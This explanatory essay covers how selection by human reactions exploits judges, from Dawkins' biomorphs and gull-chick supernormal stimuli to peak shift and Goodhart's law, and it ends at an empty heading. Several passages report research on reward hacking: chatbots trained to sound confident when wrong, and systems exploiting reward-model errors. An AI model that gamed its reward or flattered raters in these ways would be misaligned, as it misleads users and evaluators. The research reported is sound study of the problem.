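# How searches guided by human interest come to exploit attention and taste

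## What does it mean for a search to exploit its human judges?

A search guided by human interest makes many candidates, shows them to people, records which ones interest them, and makes more like those. Artists have used such searches to breed pictures, publishers to choose headlines, video platforms to fill feeds, and AI companies to train chatbots. The people who set up the search usually want good pictures, useful articles or true answers. But the search selects for people's reactions, and a candidate can get a reaction without having the quality that normally produces it.

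The *generator* is whatever produces the candidates, such as a mutation program, a neural network, or a population of people making videos. The *judge* is the person, group or model whose reaction decides which candidates survive. The *interest signal* is the part of that reaction that somebody records and uses for selection, such as a choice, a vote, a rating or seconds of viewing time. It leaves out much of the reaction. A person may click on a picture out of delight, puzzlement or disgust, but the record shows only a click.

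### One generation of biomorphs

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote the best-known early example of the loop for his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. His program draws small symmetrical stick figures, which he called biomorphs. Nine numbers, the figure's "genes", determine its shape by controlling a routine that grows a branching tree. His later recollection, *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, describes a screen with a parent in the middle and fourteen offspring around it. Each offspring inherits the parent's numbers with a small amount added or subtracted, so the figures look related but not identical. When the user clicks on one, it glides to the centre and the program draws fourteen new variants around it.

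In each round, the computer alters the current figure at random, and the user only chooses among the results. A single round changes very little, but the changes add up because each choice becomes the starting point for the next round. Dawkins ended up breeding insects and flowers from a routine for drawing trees. Bullock (2006), in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, observes that the drawings come to reflect the user's taste, although the user never draws anything.

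A judge's taste partly determines what a search finds, but the judge can only choose among the candidates on the screen. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, found that random mutation produces some biomorphs many orders of magnitude more often than others, with a strong bias towards simple shapes. In their simulations, a moderately fit shape that appears often can beat a fitter one that rarely appears. Butterflies could not appear at all until Dawkins added genes for symmetry and for repeated body segments.

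### Why people do the judging

Dawkins's program is a case of *interactive evolution*, an evolutionary search in which a person's choices replace a computed measure of fitness. Baker and Seltzer (1993) explain in *Evolving Line Drawings* that an ordinary evolutionary program needs a formula to score every candidate, and that writing this formula is often among the hardest parts of building the program. A person who chooses by eye doesn't have to state her criteria, or even understand them. Baker and Seltzer cite a system that Caldwell and Johnston built for victims of crime. People are bad at recalling a face feature by feature but very good at recognising one, so the victim rates composite faces for likeness and the program recombines and mutates them until a likeness appears.

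The same reasoning applies well beyond pictures. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg, where nobody knows how to write the score as a function of the robot's sensors but anyone can see whether the egg is scrambled. Hand-made formulas for interest have also worked poorly. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, note that a program rewarded for novelty can accumulate superficially different but trivial solutions.

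*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) examines which theorems the contributors to a large computer-checked library of mathematics had listed as main results. Some discovery programs rate theorems by the length of the proof relative to the statement. This formula ranked a listed theorem above an unlisted one in about 69% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A weighted combination of many features reached 78%. The formula therefore captures some of what mathematicians pick out but misses a good deal, and a program that relied on it alone would pursue theorems that the formula wrongly rates highly.

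A judge matters most in *open-ended search*, which has no fixed target and is meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things. Starting from random scribbles, Baker and Seltzer bred butterfly shapes in a few minutes when they had no goal, but took over an hour to breed a face on purpose. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a system as open-ended to a given observer if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if, whatever the observer knows at any moment, some later product will be harder to predict, and learnable if seeing more of the past products makes later ones easier to predict. A television showing random static is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the static, later static is no harder to predict.

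*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) presents the definition from Hughes and colleagues alongside others that stress growing diversity and complexity without explicit end goals. In the Hughes definition, interest enters only when the observer decides which features of the products are worth predicting. The definition includes no safeguard for an observer who is easily fooled about what is interesting.

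### Stand-ins for the judge

People are slow judges, and they tire. In *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018), users breed images of shoes and faces by picking from screens of twenty. Bontrager, Lin and colleagues identify user fatigue as a persistent problem with interactive evolution because it sets in after relatively few generations. Developers therefore look for ways to replace human judges with something faster that doesn't tire.

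A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what is wanted. The interest signal is a proxy, since a click stands in for a worthwhile read. Online platforms rely heavily on *engagement*, the behaviour they record, such as clicks, viewing time, replies and shares. A proxy tends to stop tracking the goal once somebody optimises it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

*Preference training* adjusts a model towards outputs that people rate more highly or choose over others. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it among the later stages of building a chatbot and says it largely concerns style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Preference training often uses a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict human ratings, to score outputs during training. Lambert calls reward models proxy objectives, so training with one selects outputs by a proxy for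 human judgement.

The usual reward model gives each output a numerical score. If output A scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and output B scores *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices. Training uses only the outcomes of comparisons, so two answers that win equally often get the same score, even if one wins because it is correct and the other because it only sounds correct.

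People can make the choices behind the scores very quickly. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and an answer took three to five seconds on average. Between half an hour and five hours of this work was enough to train a system for a task. The method is meant to use little human time, and it worked well for many of their tasks. But it also means that a reward model trained on judgments of a few seconds each can steer a very long search.

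Some searches use a model of human interest, rather than people, to choose what to pursue. Zhang and colleagues ask a language model which tasks a person would find interesting for a game-playing program to learn next, and cut the chance of practising a boring task to a thousandth. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes psychology experiments designed and revised by a program, guided by an "interestingness signal" from a critic model, with human participants checking the best discoveries afterwards. These models of human interest can have blind spots of their own.

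### Three ways to win without deserving it

A search *exploits* its judges when its results score higher on the interest signal but informed judgement does not confirm the gain. *Informed judgement* is what the same judge would say with more time, more information or experience of using the thing being judged. Such gains arise in at least three ways.

The first is the *supernormal stimulus*, an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one an animal evolved or learned to respond to. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen reported that an oystercatcher, a wading bird, will try to brood a giant dummy egg rather than its own. The bird's preference for larger eggs is useful among real eggs, which never get that big.

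A search can also produce things that are eye-catching but shallow. Dorin (2001), in *Aesthetic Fitness and Artificial Evolution for the Selection of Imagery*, makes this complaint about pictures bred by human selection. He writes that one can exclaim over a good one but could do the same over millions of others, and he asks where the excellent ones are. Such a picture gives real but brief pleasure and offers nothing on a second look. Dorin is an artist judging other people's pictures, though, and only the people who chose them could say whether they felt let down.

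Other outputs are tuned to a quirk of particular judges. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people who label chatbot answers work under time pressure and with ambiguous instructions, and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If one company's labellers share that habit, preference training will teach the chatbot to sound confident, though a panel of specialists might rate the same answers lower.

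Changing the panel can expose a quirk of the old judges, but it won't help against a supernormal stimulus if all the new judges respond to it in the same way. It therefore matters how much of taste is shared. Gangloff found that most taste in theorems is shared. One set of weights kept 91 to 99% of the predictive signal for three different ways of singling out results. Individual authors still had small preferences of their own, which were stable from one half of their papers to the other. A search with enough candidates could find weaknesses in either shared or individual taste.

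### Asking the same judge again

The test for exploitation is whether judges still approve of what they chose once they know more about it. A reader who clicked on a headline can be asked, after reading the article, whether it was worth opening. Someone who preferred one chatbot answer can be asked again with a reference book to hand, or after acting on the answer. If they still approve, the search found something they value, and any approval that is lost was gained by exploitation. Exploitation is often a matter of degree, since a picture can be a little less good than it first looked.

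A similar test comes from the debate over "nudges", changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) makes a similar distinction for online platforms between the apparent utility measured by engagement and the actual utility users get. In its mathematical model, engagement is a good proxy for actual utility on some platforms and for some kinds of content but not for others, so high engagement alone is not evidence of exploitation.

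A critic's contempt for a painting doesn't show that it exploits its viewers. Aaron Meskin, Matthew Kieran and their colleagues showed people landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and by Thomas Kinkade, a hugely popular American whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". According to the University of Leeds, in *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, greater exposure made people like the Millais paintings more and the Kinkades less. The viewers' declining enjoyment of the Kinkades is the kind of evidence that can show exploitation, though it concerns only one painter and reveals little about people who have lived happily with a Kinkade on the wall for twenty years. If those owners still enjoy the picture, it doesn't count as exploiting them, and the critic simply has different taste.

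The test is harder to apply to pure entertainment, where the reaction may be all that anyone wanted. Someone who watches a silly video for a laugh and laughs has got what they wanted, and no later use of the video could show otherwise. They may still regret spending an evening on fifty such videos, but that regret is about the habit, and they can feel it while still thinking each video was funny.

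A deeper problem arises when exposure itself changes people's tastes. People tend to like a thing more after meeting it repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, describe a 2003 study in which James Cutting briefly showed students Impressionist paintings, with the lesser-known ones appearing four times as often as the famous ones. This shifted the students' liking towards the lesser-known works. Months of seeing one style in a feed might likewise lead a person to approve of it, and a later survey would count that approval in the style's favour.

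Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, concedes that nudges raise this difficulty. One can check the outcome against people's earlier preferences if those were clear, but when the nudge creates the preference, people might be content with either of two quite different outcomes, so their contentment can't be used to choose between them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a harder case, in which an experience may change a person's values so much that they approve of it afterwards only because of the change. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, doubts that people always have a settled preference to appeal to, because behavioural economists have found that people do not rank their options in a stable way.

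These objections limit the test but do not invalidate it. It works best when time or information reveals something definite, such as a wrong answer or an article that lacks what its headline promised. It is weakest when the later judgement is itself a product of the search. In those cases it helps to ask people beforehand what they hope to get, or to compare them with similar people who were not exposed to the search's results. Sometimes nobody will be able to tell whether the search exploited its judges.

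### No deceiver required

Exploitation here does not require intent. The biomorph program adds and subtracts small amounts at random and has no information about the user. If the user is drawn to shapes that look like eyes, those shapes will spread through the population because the figures that have them get more offspring. Preference training adjusts the numbers in a neural network in much the same way, strengthening whatever raised the score. Christiano and colleagues use the word "exploiting" for a system that benefits from errors in its reward model, without needing a motive to explain it.

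The makers can be honest too. Christiano and colleagues wanted a better way to tell machines what people really want. A video maker who copies last month's most-watched thumbnail may sincerely believe it is the better picture, and the viewing figures support that belief.

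## Why can an artificial stimulus attract more than the real thing?

Animals often respond to a few features of an object and ignore the rest. A crude artificial object can therefore trigger the response if it has those features, and can draw a stronger response than the natural object if they are exaggerated. Niko Tinbergen and other ethologists worked this out from the 1930s onwards by presenting animals with models and counting their responses.

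In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) calls the effective features "sign stimuli". Much of his own evidence comes from the three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose males develop a red belly in spring and defend territories against each other. The males attacked rough models with red undersides much more intensely than even lifelike models without red. They also courted a simple dummy with a swollen belly, like that of a female full of eggs, but barely responded to a real dead fish with a normal belly. David Lack found something similar in robins, which attacked a bundle of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young bird with a brown breast.

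The dead fish and the young robin lost because they lacked the decisive feature. Eggs were a harder test, because a real egg has every feature an egg should have. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, swapped real eggs for fakes in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* reports that the gulls took little notice of the pattern of spots and did not try to retrieve a flat egg beside the nest, but would do almost anything to retrieve a big one, even if it was square with rounded corners.

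### Gull chicks and the banded rod

A herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot on the lower half. Chicks peck at the spot, and the parent responds by bringing up food. To find out what the chicks were responding to, Tinbergen showed them cardboard heads whose yellow bills had patches of various colours. In the figures he published in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, though biologists often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen later blamed his method, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted his figures to allow for this.

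Machteld (2013), a biologist who studied under Carel ten Cate at Leiden, recounts that Tinbergen left data sheets and models there when he moved to Oxford, and that ten Cate noticed discrepancies between the sheets and the published accounts. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, then ran the experiment both ways with replicas of the models. When they showed the red-patched model more often than the rest, red did not come first, because the chicks lost interest in it more than in the others. When they showed all the models equally often, red won. Tinbergen's adjusted figures were therefore roughly right, although he never ran the experiment that would have justified them. The same problem can affect any selection made by counting reactions, since a candidate's score can fall simply because the judges have seen it too often.

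In 1950 Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported an experiment in which they showed newly hatched gull chicks a series of cardboard heads, each slightly altered. Some alterations, such as a long, narrow bill, increased the pecking. But the chicks responded more strongly to a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip than to any of the heads, even though the rod looked quite unlike a gull. Tinbergen and Perdeck ran no statistical test on the difference.

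Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison with lesser black-backed gulls, a closely related species. Her chicks hatched in an incubator, so none had ever seen a parent's bill. In one experiment, 31 chicks averaged 21.7 pecks in 30 seconds at the rod and 17.1 at a cardboard gull's head. In another, with 22 chicks, she gave the cardboard head one feature of the rod at a time.

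| Object shown | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Plain cardboard head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a bill twice as long | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill and a yellow spot | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Red rod with three white rings | 20.9 |

The white stripes made the most difference, although no gull has white stripes on its bill. The gains from the four separate features add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's total gain of 10.5 over the plain head. The chicks seem to have added up the attractive features without requiring the whole to look like a gull.

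The rod's lead almost disappeared in a further experiment, where it drew 22.0 pecks and the plain head 20.1. Most of the other models in that experiment had three of the rod's four features, and Ross-Smith suggests that these attractive models raised the chicks' pecking in general. The same kind of cardboard head drew about twice as many pecks in one setting as in another, so its score depended partly on which other models were presented.

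Researchers haven't settled why chicks prefer the rod. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, where the red spot looks long and thin. But when Ross-Smith made a cardboard model of that view, chicks pecked at it no more than at the ordinary profile. The idea also doesn't explain the rod's stripes. Ross-Smith found some support for another explanation, that the rod resembles food. Parents feed young chicks reddish, segmented worms, and chicks in her feeding tests chose items that shared some of the rod's properties. This fits an earlier observation by Conover and Miller, whose chicks made peeping calls in front of model heads but stayed fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. If chicks take the rod for a worm, it attracts them as food and not as an improved parent, and researchers can't distinguish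 the two by counting pecks.

Stripes attract many pecks from gull chicks, but Ross-Smith points out that a striped bill could do harm, because constant pecking uses up a chick's energy and the chick has to switch its attention from the bill to the food. The red spot also varies with the adult's health, so a mate can judge condition from it, which a white stripe might not allow. These pressures limit how exaggerated a real bill can become, but they don't apply to a painted rod or a picture generated by a program.

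### Peak shift

Thickening the rod increased the chicks' pecking only up to a point. When Ross-Smith varied its thickness, the chicks pecked most at rods of 3 to 4.5 millimetres, about 18.6 times in 30 seconds, compared with 13.3 times at a rod of 1 millimetre and 15.7 times at one of 12 millimetres. Psychologists who study learning call a similar pattern *peak shift*. An animal that has learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one often responds most to a third stimulus, which differs from the unrewarded one in the same direction as the rewarded one does, but by more.

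*Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* (Livesey and McLaren, 2009) describes Hanson's original demonstration from 1957. Hanson rewarded pigeons with food for responding to light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, but not for responding to 560. When he tested them on other wavelengths, they strongly preferred 540 to the rewarded 550. Their responding dropped sharply at 530 and below.

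Kenneth Spence proposed a mechanism in 1937. Reward builds up a tendency to respond (excitation), and the absence of reward builds up a tendency to hold back (inhibition). Each tendency spreads to other stimuli, more weakly the less similar they are, and the strength of the animal's response to a stimulus is the excitation minus the inhibition.

A small calculation shows how this moves the peak. Let *x* be a position along some range of stimuli, such as colours, with the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the unrewarded one at −1. Let excitation be a bell curve of height 1 around the rewarded stimulus, and inhibition a bell curve half as high around the unrewarded one. Then:

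response = exp(−*x*²/2) − 0.5·exp(−(*x* + 1)²/2)

| Position *x* | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The excitation curve peaks at the rewarded stimulus, so it is flat there, while the inhibition curve is still falling steeply. A small step to the right therefore removes more inhibition than excitation. Further right, the excitation curve steepens until the two slopes are equal at *x* ≈ 0.29, the solution of *x* = 0.5(*x* + 1)·exp(−*x* − 0.5). Moving from 0 to 0.29 removes about twice as much inhibition as excitation, which makes the response about 6% stronger than at 0, even though no stimulus at 0.29 was ever rewarded.

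The size of the shift depends on the position, breadth and height of the curves. If the unrewarded stimulus is at −2, less inhibition reaches the rewarded one and the peak moves back to about 0.11. In Hanson's pigeons, the peak shifted by roughly the whole gap between the two training colours. Reproducing that shift in this model requires broader curves and somewhat stronger inhibition.

Peak shift depends on learning, whereas Ross-Smith's incubator chicks had no experience of parents. For this reason, ethologists and psychologists long treated peak shift and supernormality separately. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed how insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including people, respond to unfamiliar stimuli. They found much the same patterns in learned and inherited responses, and no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormality.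 On this view, natural selection can have the same effect as Hanson's training. Birds that sat on eggs left more descendants than birds that sat on pebbles, and the inherited response may be strongest for something that differs more from a pebble than any real egg does. Ross-Smith reports that some biologists still distinguish the two because peak shift can only exaggerate an existing feature, while a supernormal response can also favour an entirely new one.

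The review also distinguishes two kinds of change in a stimulus. Changing the colour redistributes a fixed amount of stimulation among the sense cells, and responses usually peak close to the familiar colour. Raising the intensity, as with a brighter light, increases the total stimulation. Responses then often keep rising, and some new stimuli draw a much stronger response than familiar ones.

In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist offer an explanation based on how much two stimuli overlap. They describe each stimulus by the activity it produces in each sense cell, on a scale from 0 to 1. To calculate the overlap, they multiply the two stimuli's activities cell by cell and add the products. Suppose a familiar light produces an activity of 0.5 in each of two cells. Its overlap with itself is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A brighter light that produces 0.8 in each cell has an overlap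 of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 with the familiar light, which is more than the familiar light's overlap with itself.

In their model, the response to a new stimulus depends on its overlap with the rewarded stimulus minus its overlap with the unrewarded one. When only intensity varies, this difference keeps growing in the direction from the unrewarded stimulus to the rewarded one, even if that means lower intensity, until the cells reach their limits. In a 1975 experiment by Huff, Sherman and Cohn, rats learned to respond to noise at either 78 or 87 decibels and not at the other level. They responded more as the noise moved from the unrewarded level towards the rewarded one, whichever was louder. Inherited preferences follow a similar pattern. Male grayling butterflies chased paper-like grey dummies of females more often the darker they were, and gulls choosing between grey dummy eggs consistently preferred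 the lighter shade, although they did not reliably prefer pure white.

A search that selects on hue should therefore settle on hues slightly beyond the familiar range, but one that selects on brightness or loudness may keep increasing it until it reaches the limits of the screen, the speaker or the sense organ.

### Preferences that nobody trained

Peak shift works along a dimension that connects the rewarded and unrewarded stimuli. But chicks also respond to white stripes on a bill, which don't lie on any obvious dimension of that kind. Biologists describe such cases with the broader idea of *receiver bias*, a tendency to respond to certain features whether or not they indicate anything useful.

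Anthony Arak and Magnus Enquist argued in 1993 that any recognition system will have biases of this kind, which they called "hidden preferences". Such a preference stays hidden until a suitable signal appears. Arak and Enquist simulated the receivers of signals with small neural networks, in which simulated sense cells pass activity through weighted connections to an output. The strength of the output represents the strength of the response. Training, which represents both evolution and learning, adjusts the weights until the network responds to a target signal and not to others. The trained networks also responded strongly to some signals that had not been used in training.

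A recogniser with three sensors is enough to show why this happens. Each sensor is on (1) or off (0), and the recogniser multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. Suppose it is trained to give the target pattern 110 a score of 1 and the pattern 011 a score of −1. The weights 2, −1 and 0 produce these scores, and so do the weights 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. With the first set of weights, the new pattern 100 scores 2, twice as much as the target, but with the second it scores only 0.5. Training fixed the scores of only two patterns, so the scores of others, such as 100, depend on which weights the recogniser ends up with.

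Larger networks have more of this freedom. Networks trained on the same target can acquire quite different hidden preferences, and the new signals that excite them need not look alike. If the signals can evolve too, those that happen to excite the receivers spread. Ross-Smith explains that simulations of this process produce exaggerated signals for no adaptive reason.

Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that such simple networks were misleading. The networks had few units and processed one-dimensional patterns, and real animals may recognise things very differently. Dawkins and Guilford also disputed that the networks' responses to exaggerated signals closely resemble peak shift or supernormal responses. They thought the preference for symmetry that some networks developed might be an artefact of how the modellers had set them up. They accepted that more sophisticated networks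 capture known properties of real visual systems.

The objection is a good reason not to draw detailed conclusions from a network with a handful of cells, such as that peahens will like a certain tail. It is weaker against the general point that training on a few examples leaves responses to everything else open, because a richer recogniser has more ways to satisfy its training. Experiments on animals are needed to find out whether they actually have hidden preferences.

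Several such experiments have found preferences for features that a species lacks. Male least auklets, which are small seabirds, have no crest, but Ross-Smith describes females that preferred males wearing the crest of a related species. In one frog species, females preferred mating calls that ended with an extra sound their own males never make. The preference seems to have existed before any male could benefit from it. Female fish of various species prefer red mates whether or not their own males are red, probably because red also marks nutritious food.

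A bias from another activity can work in the same way. In one species of fiddler crab, females favour males that build mud pillars beside their burrows. Crabs crossing open ground tend to run towards upright objects, which offer some shelter from predators, and this tendency seems to draw females to the pillars. The female is not necessarily worse off, since a nearby pillar may let her spend less time watching for danger and more time assessing the male. These cases show that receivers can have a preference before the preferred trait exists, and that following it need not harm them. They don't show that the brain of an auklet or a crab works like Arak and Enquist's networks.

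### How far does this carry to people?

People also show peak shift, although in many experiments their responses keep rising all the way to the extreme. Livesey and McLaren trained 32 students to tell apart two very similar greens, one slightly yellower and one bluer, by pressing a left or right key. Trials with unrelated patterns separated the greens so that the students couldn't compare them directly. By the end of training, the students were right about 67% of the time. The researchers then tested them, without feedback, on fifteen hues from greenish yellow to greenish blue. Accuracy was higher for hues three steps beyond the training greens than for the greens themselves, and dipped slightly towards the ends of the range.

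As the test went on, the dip disappeared and the students did best on the most extreme hues. A second experiment linked the early peak shift to students who could not say how the two greens differed. Livesey and McLaren conclude that people first respond to physical similarity and change their approach once they find a rule. Someone who has worked out that the yellower colour goes with the left key finds the yellowest colour easiest. An earlier study by Jones and McLaren found the same split with brightness. After normal training, people named the correct rule and did best at the extremes. After half the training, most could not name the rule, and their accuracy peaked closer to the trained stimuli.

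People so often differ from pigeons on simple scales such as weight, brightness or the angle of a line because they follow rules they can put into words. When the stimuli were hard to describe, such as arrangements of abstract shapes or faces blended by computer, people produced a peaked curve, as pigeons do. A person who judges pictures by a verbal rule, such as "the more detail the better", might therefore reward extremes that a person judging by feel would reject. This is a guess, because the experiments tested whether people sorted stimuli correctly, not whether they liked them.

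Evidence about what humans like is thinner. Ross-Smith cites 2006 work by Costa and Corazza as showing that people prefer exaggerated versions of certain physical features. She also mentions the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran's argument that art appeals to people because of supernormal responses to colour and form. His idea is suggestive, but it would have to explain why people tire of some exaggerated pictures and return to others for years. There are also competing explanations of what people like, such as how easily they can take something in.

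### Pictures bred for brain cells

A more direct approach is to select pictures by how neurons respond to them. In 2019, Carlos Ponce, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues showed a monkey images generated by a neural network, recorded how strongly a visual neuron fired at each one, and bred the next generation from the images that made it fire most. This works like the biomorph program, except that a neuron's response replaces the user's choice. The resulting images made neurons fire more strongly than large collections of natural pictures did. Some resembled animals or familiar people, but others didn't look like anything we have a name for.

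In *Designing salient, naturalistic “super-stimuli” with deep generative models*, Mukherjee, Parashar and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to regions of the human brain. Testing each picture on a person in a scanner would be slow, so they used a model that predicts brain activity instead. They trained it on scans of two people who had each viewed 10,000 images. An evolutionary program then bred pictures for the highest predicted activity in a chosen region. The predictions rose over the generations, although some of the rise may have been error, because selecting for high predictions also favours pictures whose activity the model overestimates.

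Pictures bred for an early visual area turned into textures, and those bred for a region that responds to faces acquired face-like features. Both soon stopped resembling the kind of object they were supposed to show, so Mukherjee and colleagues added a program that altered any picture it could no longer classify with enough confidence. One attempt to breed a telephone for the face region produced a human face on top of a rotary dial.

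Five people then had their brains scanned while they looked at pictures bred for two different regions of the visual brain. Each set activated its target region more than the other set did. This confirms that the method can target a region, but the scans did not compare the bred pictures with natural photographs, so they cannot show that the bred pictures produce stronger responses than photographs in people, as they did in monkeys.

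Ten people also took a memory test, in which they pressed a button whenever a picture matched the one shown two pictures earlier. They did better with pictures bred for a mid-level visual area than with comparison pictures, which came from the same starting points but were selected at random because the program had shuffled their scores. They did no better with pictures bred for the earliest visual area. Mukherjee and colleagues interpret the improvement as a sign that the pictures captured attention, but it is weak evidence about attention in general because the group was small and the improvement appeared for only one of the two areas.

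A strong neural response is also different from a preference. An unshaded light bulb strongly activates visual cells, but people look away from it. A face on a telephone dial may excite a face region because it has many of the features the region responds to, but the viewer may find it fascinating, funny or repellent. An experimenter would have to let people choose between bred and natural pictures to learn whether they prefer the bred ones, then ask them again after they had lived with their choices to learn whether the pictures exploit them.

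## Why does strong selection find the flaws in a judge?

Any judge overrates some candidates and underrates others. The candidate with the highest score tends to be a good one, but it also tends to be one that the judge overrates. To see how much each contributes, write a candidate's score as

*S* = *V* + *B*

where *V* is its value on informed judgement and *B* is the judge's bias or error about it. The search selects on *S* alone.

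Suppose that *V* and *B* are independent and that each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero. The standard deviation is 1 for *V* and 2 for *B*, so the judge's errors vary twice as much as real quality does. Because the variances of independent quantities add, the score has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. Value accounts for one fifth of that variance. With normal distributions, it also accounts, on average, for one fifth of any given score, so a candidate that scores 5 has an expected value of 1 and an expected error of 4.

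The best of 10 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.24. Multiplying these figures by 2.24, the standard deviation of the scores, gives the winner's expected score, of which one fifth is value and four fifths is error.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Its value *V* | Its error *B* | Value of the winner if the judge made no errors |
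|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 8.7 | 4.9 |

The longer search is still worthwhile, since the best of 1,000 is worth about twice as much as the best of 10, but most of the gain in score is error. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) states that, in this model, the gain in score from *N* candidates grows roughly as √(2 ln *N*) when *N* is large, and value's share of that gain stays fixed at the square of the correlation between score and value.

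### Errors with heavy tails

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, but its best-known wording is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The normal model supports only a mild version of the law, because in that model selecting harder on the score always adds some value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends largely on how often the judge makes very large errors.

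A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values are rare but not nearly as rare as in a normal distribution. For example, suppose a judge is exactly right about most candidates but hugely overrates one in every 1,000. Suppose also that these errors vary so much in size that a candidate's value hardly affects which overrated candidate wins. If the search finds no overrated candidates, the most valuable candidate wins. Otherwise an overrated candidate wins, and its expected value is about 0, the average for all candidates.

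| Candidates | Chance that none is hugely overrated | Expected value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 0.0 |

Someone who tested this judge on 100 candidates would probably find no fault with it, but a search that used it to choose from 10,000 would do no better than picking at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same rise and fall when value lies between fixed limits and errors follow a power law, a common type of heavy-tailed distribution. In one of their examples, the score and the value have a correlation above 0.9999 across all candidates. Yet as selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the selected candidates rises, then falls sharply to what it would be with no selection.

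When raising a strict threshold lowers the average value of the candidates that pass, the better ones among them score lower, on average, than the worse ones. Suppose a candidate's score is its value plus an error, the threshold is 10, and errors follow a power law in which those above any level average 1.5 times that level. A candidate of value 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass. Errors that large average 15, so the candidates of value 0 that pass have an average score of 15. A candidate of value 1 needs an error of at least 9. Errors that large average 13.5, so the candidates of value 1 that pass have an average score of 14.5.

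Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They consider a search that keeps any candidate whose score passes a threshold, and they raise the threshold without limit. The expected value of what it keeps falls back to the plain average under these conditions:

- Value and error are independent, and value has a finite average.
- The error is heavy-tailed in the sense that when two errors add up to something very large, one of them is usually responsible for nearly all of it.
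- Very high values are rarer than equally large errors, by a factor that grows faster than the threshold itself.

But they also prove that expected value grows without limit as selection gets stronger if value has no upper limit and large errors become rare faster than any exponential curve, as normal errors do. Heavy tails in value can even help. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if value and error both follow power laws and value has the heavier tail, the score becomes an excellent guide among the top candidates. A rather poor judge might therefore be good enough in a field where a few works are vastly better than the rest.

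These results all depend on value and error being independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the judge is exactly right about very good and very bad candidates, but its errors on middling ones are normally distributed with mean zero. Strong selection still picks middling candidates, because only they can receive large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has the heaviest tails for the worst candidates and selection drives the expected value down without limit.

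Dependence between a judge's errors and true value may matter more in practice than heavy-tailed errors. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 passages of chatbot text with an openly available reward model, the scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them. Yet Gao and colleagues had found that optimising hard against a reward model lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence explains this decline.

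### Surface and substance on one budget

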